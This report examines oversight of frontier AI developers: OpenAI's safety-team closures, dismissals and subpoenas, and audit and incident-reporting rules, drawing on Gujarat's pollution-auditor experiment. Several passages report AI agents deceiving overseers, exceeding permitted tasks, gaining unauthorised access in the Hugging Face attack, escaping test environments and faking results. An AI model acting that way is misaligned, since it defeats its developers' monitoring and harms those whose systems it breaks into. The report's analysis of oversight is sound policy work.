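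Dispersing a safety team can be sensible, because a researcher who sits with the people training a model may notice a problem months before a separate team would. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can object to a launch, while a safety researcher on a product team may report to the person who wants to launch. To tell whether safety work continued after a reorganisation, an outsider would need to know how many people still did it, how much computing power they had, and who could take their objections to the board. OpenAI has not published this information for the teams it closed.

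OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders had already decided to leave, so the closures are weak evidence of retaliation. They more strongly suggest that OpenAI saw no need to replace its most prominent internal critics with people in similar positions.

### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, which companies in a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received one.

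One critic of OpenAI was Encode, a small group that backed SB 53 and later helped organise the 2026 petition. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs another critical group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

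Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it and whether Musk was involved. The question was reasonable, since Musk had a clear interest in blocking the restructuring. Encode said Musk didn't fund it. But OpenAI didn't need messages about a state safety bill to find out whether he did.

The requests could also discourage employees from speaking. A former employee who talks to an advocacy group in confidence has to consider whether OpenAI might later obtain the messages. This risk exists even if OpenAI only wanted evidence against Musk.

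Achiam, who still led the Mission Alignment team, objected publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledging that he might be risking his career. He also warned against OpenAI becoming a "frightening power" instead of a virtuous one. OpenAI didn't dismiss him. It closed his team about four months later but gave him a senior title, and there is no public evidence that the closure was connected to his criticism. His case is some evidence that a well-known employee can criticise OpenAI publicly and keep his job, at least if he doesn't disclose secrets.

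### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also listened to its safety staff, even at the expense of a planned release. In late September 2026, days before the three dismissals, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

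This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests sometimes affect its commercial decisions. The company was competing closely with Anthropic and Google, yet it released nothing in the model's place until GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Constantin, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October.

Still, safety was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its permissions, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack could have brought regulation or lawsuits. A harder case would be a popular model that gives dangerous help to a few criminals. OpenAI also controlled the tests and decided what to say about the results, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

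A company can take its own test results seriously and still punish people who discuss them with outsiders. The three researchers wrote that they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly at OpenAI until the week of their dismissal. They also counted the company's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements.

### Comparable cases at other developers

Google had a similar dispute several years earlier. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models without a fuller explanation. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its security rules by taking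 confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. As at OpenAI, the company cited its information rules, and Mitchell's supporters suspected that she was really dismissed for her criticism. Google also changed how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to teams building generative AI. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him for reporting serious security failures. Meta said he had performed poorly. Although the case isn't about frontier AI, it concerns how the company treats staff who report risks.

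Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in February 2025. He said the company had told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post that ranked its unreleased Grok 3 model below some competitors in coding ability. The post was a harmless opinion, so the demand suggests xAI interpreted confidentiality broadly.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have had a comparable public dismissal, and its critics have tended to resign. According to NPR, one researcher left in 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and gave warnings about AI that drew lawmakers' attention. A company where people resign over safety may treat its critics better than one that dismisses them, but some people resign because they expect to achieve nothing by staying.

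### Why OpenAI appears so often

OpenAI has nearly twice as many staff as Anthropic, according to LinkedIn's figures, which explains some of the difference between them. One investigation led to both 2024 dismissals and another to all three in 2026, so it makes sense to count each group as one event. If such events happened at random and at the same rate per employee, Anthropic would have had about one by now on average, with about a 35% chance of none. The difference between two events and none is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI treats its staff worse.

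Press attention also has a large effect. The Wall Street Journal reported the October dismissals on the day they happened. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, but the public never learned most of their names or whether any of them had raised a concern. Many researchers joined OpenAI because of its stated mission, and they know journalists, legislators and one another. The absence of such disputes at xAI isn't reassuring, because a company with few safety researchers would have few to dismiss, and one former employee told The Verge in 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there.

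Size and publicity can't explain OpenAI's decisions to write exit agreements that threatened employees' vested equity and to ask advocacy groups for their communications with former employees. These are the clearest examples of conduct that discourages criticism, and neither depends on a disputed account of why someone lost a job. The dismissals would be equally strong evidence if OpenAI's records showed that it punished critics for things it let other employees do.

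## Audits and reporting duties that do not depend on the company's consent

OpenAI's records would probably show why it dismissed its researchers, but outsiders have no general right to read them. A law can give outsiders such rights by requiring a company to report accidents or admit an auditor. Even then, the company may be able to pick a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor reads, or ignore the findings.

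### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends on the answers to five questions.

- Who chooses the auditor? A company that chooses can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.
- Who pays? An auditor who hopes for next year's fee has a reason to please the company, even if nobody asks for a favour.
- What may the auditor demand? If the company selects the documents, an honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion.
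- Who sees the result? If only managers read a report, outsiders can't tell whether they fixed the problems in it.
- What follows a bad result? If the answer is nothing, the company has little reason to change.

An audit can be independent of the company in some ways but not in others. For example, METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI chose the investigators and could limit their questions.

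### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban dishonest auditors. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

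Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
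2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked some of those plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

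Under the old system, 93% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they made many of them up. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

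The plants also polluted less, with average pollution about six months after the last audits 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate relies heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

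The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began. A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

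Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. But it still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which funded the experiment. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that the state may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Without the rechecks, the regulator is less likely to catch auditors who lie.

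The regulator had also never acted on the audit reports it already had. Plant owners had sued to end the programme, citing this failure, but in 2010 the state's High Court kept it and ordered the regulator to act on the reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### What carries over to AI

A frontier AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a textile plant in Gujarat that hires its own pollution auditor. Paying auditors centrally, a reform tested in Gujarat, would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could set the fees and pay the auditors from it. A second team could also recheck some of an auditor's work without warning.

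Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations have tested frontier models in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An AI auditor might also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields, so a regulator could assign each developer an auditor for three years and then rotate them. With so few auditors, the same people would see several competitors' secrets, but this needn't prevent rotation, since METR has already seen such secrets at four companies.

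The biggest difference is in measurement. Gujarat's engineers measured airborne particles with standard equipment against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no similar agreed number for the danger that a model will escape control. Even METR's estimate of how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone varied more than twentyfold, depending on how METR counted cheating. If honest auditors can disagree by that much, a recheck can't show who is wrong, and a bonus for accuracy would mainly reward auditors for agreeing with the people who recheck them.

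Many questions about a company's conduct have fairly clear answers. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it had promised to run before a launch, or how many days passed between a monitoring alert and a report to the board. Rechecking auditors' findings, as was done in Gujarat, would already work for these questions.

### Incident and audit duties now in law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires annual independent audits. Neither California nor New York has a comparable duty, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

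| Law | Scope | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | The content of its safety framework, and whether to hire outside reviewers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same |
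| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The content of its framework, and the choice of auditor |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for companies that sign the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | How to assess and reduce risks, and whether to sign the code |

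The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a company can't avoid them by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models so far were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The states also depend on a single office, the attorney general's, to seek penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that New York also bars private lawsuits. If the attorney general does nothing about a bad report, a citizen can't sue under these laws to force the company to comply.

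The EU also has the best rules on who chooses the auditor. If a company's documents don't show whether it has obeyed the law, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. But it can do this only in particular circumstances, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would have counted

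The incident reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July 2026 and told the public the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. A report of the unauthorised activity that some OpenAI staff noticed in late May would have been far more useful.

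But that activity probably wasn't reportable under the state laws. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident. Because the agents apparently injured nobody in May, their behaviour would have counted only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even then, it wouldn't have counted if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the behaviour in May didn't meet that standard, and the attack itself might not have met it either.

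The EU's code of practice fits the attack better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches as well as deaths and injuries, but it might not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

A good reporting rule would cover any agent that gains access its developer hadn't authorised and uses it outside the test environment, whether or not it hurts anyone. Requiring a report of every odd thing an agent does would give officials too many trivial reports to read. A developer could send a short report within three days and the details later. Illinois already lets developers amend their reports.

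### How independent the Illinois audits will be

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and the law's publication rules. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

| Question | Gujarat's old system | The Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
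|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| What may the auditor demand? | Pollution samples and a view of the plant | The same | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| Who sees the result? | The plant and the regulator | The same | The developer in full, the state and the public with redactions |
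| What follows a bad result? | Anything from a letter to closure, though the regulator seldom used the audits | The same penalties, with more reliable reports | Possible fines |

Illinois auditors will have very good access, but the companies they audit will choose and pay them, much as in the system that failed in Gujarat. The Illinois law also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor. AI auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's were, since they have more of a public reputation to lose, but the law does little to help them stay honest.

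The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials get the redacted version too. The attorney general might be able to demand the removed information in a lawsuit, but would need to suspect a violation before starting one.

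A bad audit doesn't stop a release. The auditor describes any material failures and recommends improvements, and the attorney general can then seek a fine. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity could easily cost more, especially for a company about to sell shares, so the published report may have a greater effect than the fine.

Illinois could adopt the most important lesson from Gujarat fairly easily. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could assign the auditors itself and add their fees to that charge.

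### Proposals for deeper scrutiny

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews that would resemble the Illinois audits but be voluntary. The reviews wouldn't assess whether a company's framework itself is good enough. No type of firm has all the necessary skills, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm, which knows how to check compliance and protect secrets, with an evaluator such as METR, which understands the models. One of the paper's authors works at METR, but the suggestion still makes sense.

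Their proposal ranges from very weak to fairly demanding. In the weakest version, the reviewer reads only high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place. This would tell outsiders almost nothing. In the most demanding version, reviewers interview staff and examine technical systems every year. The public sees a summary, and the company delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

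*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors use confidential information to judge a company's practices against outside standards as well as the company's own promises. It recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a starting point for all frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. That order is realistic, but even at the second level, auditors would still rely on the company for some of their evidence.

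Yearly audits might not explain why a particular accident happened. METR wanted independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, the deeper investigations it proposed after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need enough access to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

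METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it also suggested shorter ones to establish the basic facts quickly. Its own six days at OpenAI were closer to the shorter kind, since it couldn't run the main model or study the training data. METR had already counted 44 incidents across the industry, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to hide what agents had done. A regulator could require full investigations of the few most serious cases each year and have companies only log the rest.

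California doesn't specify what developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting on models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not outsiders can also use them. Developers would disclose details about the models' autonomy and monitoring, the share of internal computing that goes to them, and their scores on tests of AI research skills. Developers would update the scores after a major change or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would see summaries, while regulators or trusted outsiders could see sensitive details.

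Reporting duties would help officials decide what to investigate, but officials would still have to trust the company's answers. An auditor could check some of those answers fairly easily. For example, if a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes to its training code, an auditor could pick 100 changes at random and look for the reviews.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would leave companies the least choice. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme run by the US Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its model, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

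The bill does well on most of the five questions about independence, but the public might still learn little from the tests if the government kept them secret. Gathering the weights of several leading models in one department would also create an attractive target for spies. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the developers' own computers. It would also need enough experts to finish its tests quickly, or the programme could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

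### Objections to compulsory audits

Auditors may leak secrets, but many audits don't require access to the most valuable ones. An auditor can check from dated records whether a company ran a test, without receiving a copy of the model. The Illinois law lets companies require auditors to work on their premises, forbid copying and restrict notes. These limits are reasonable for model weights or dangerous test answers. If a company applied them to all its material, an auditor might struggle to prove a disputed finding.

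Audit costs are hardest on small developers, so Illinois exempts those with annual revenue of $500 million or less. If an audit cost a hypothetical $5 million, the smallest covered developer would spend about 1% of its annual revenue on it. Developers could also face several overlapping audits. Illinois lets a company follow a federal law instead if that law's rules on audits and incidents are equivalent or stricter, but no such federal law exists yet.

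Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform brought $7,300 of benefits per plant at a cost of $1,300. Nobody can make an equally good estimate for AI, because the benefit depends mostly on the unknown chance of a disaster.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. A compliance audit can show only that a company kept its promises, and some promises are nearly impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input", so Anthropic would have complied whether or not it asked anyone. The researchers recommend stating when a company will consult experts and turning broad aims into specific checks. If a company promises to keep its safety case up to date after a launch, for example, a reviewer could check whether two named people monitor it and review new threats every quarter.

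But compulsory audits could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because specific promises make failure easier to prove. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum commitments. Without them, auditors should at least list the promises that were too vague to check, so that a clean report doesn't mislead readers.

Auditors may also be lenient with their clients, especially if a client provides much of their income or pays them for consulting. A well-known auditor has some reason to be strict, because it has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because reports have been unreliable even in US markets with a few large, well-known auditors. Paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work at random would be more dependable. Evaluators that take no fee, such as METR, still need developers to invite them unless the law gives them a right of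 access.

Employees may hide problems from auditors. The reasons Homewood and colleagues list include fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They also cite research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when their members shared a reward, as employees who own shares in the same company do. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and written permission to speak freely to reviewers would help.

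Illinois's AI law requires audits but does little to protect employees who speak to the auditor. Like California's SB 53, it leaves auditors off the list of people to whom safety staff can report dangers with legal protection. An engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list before the first audits begin in 2028.
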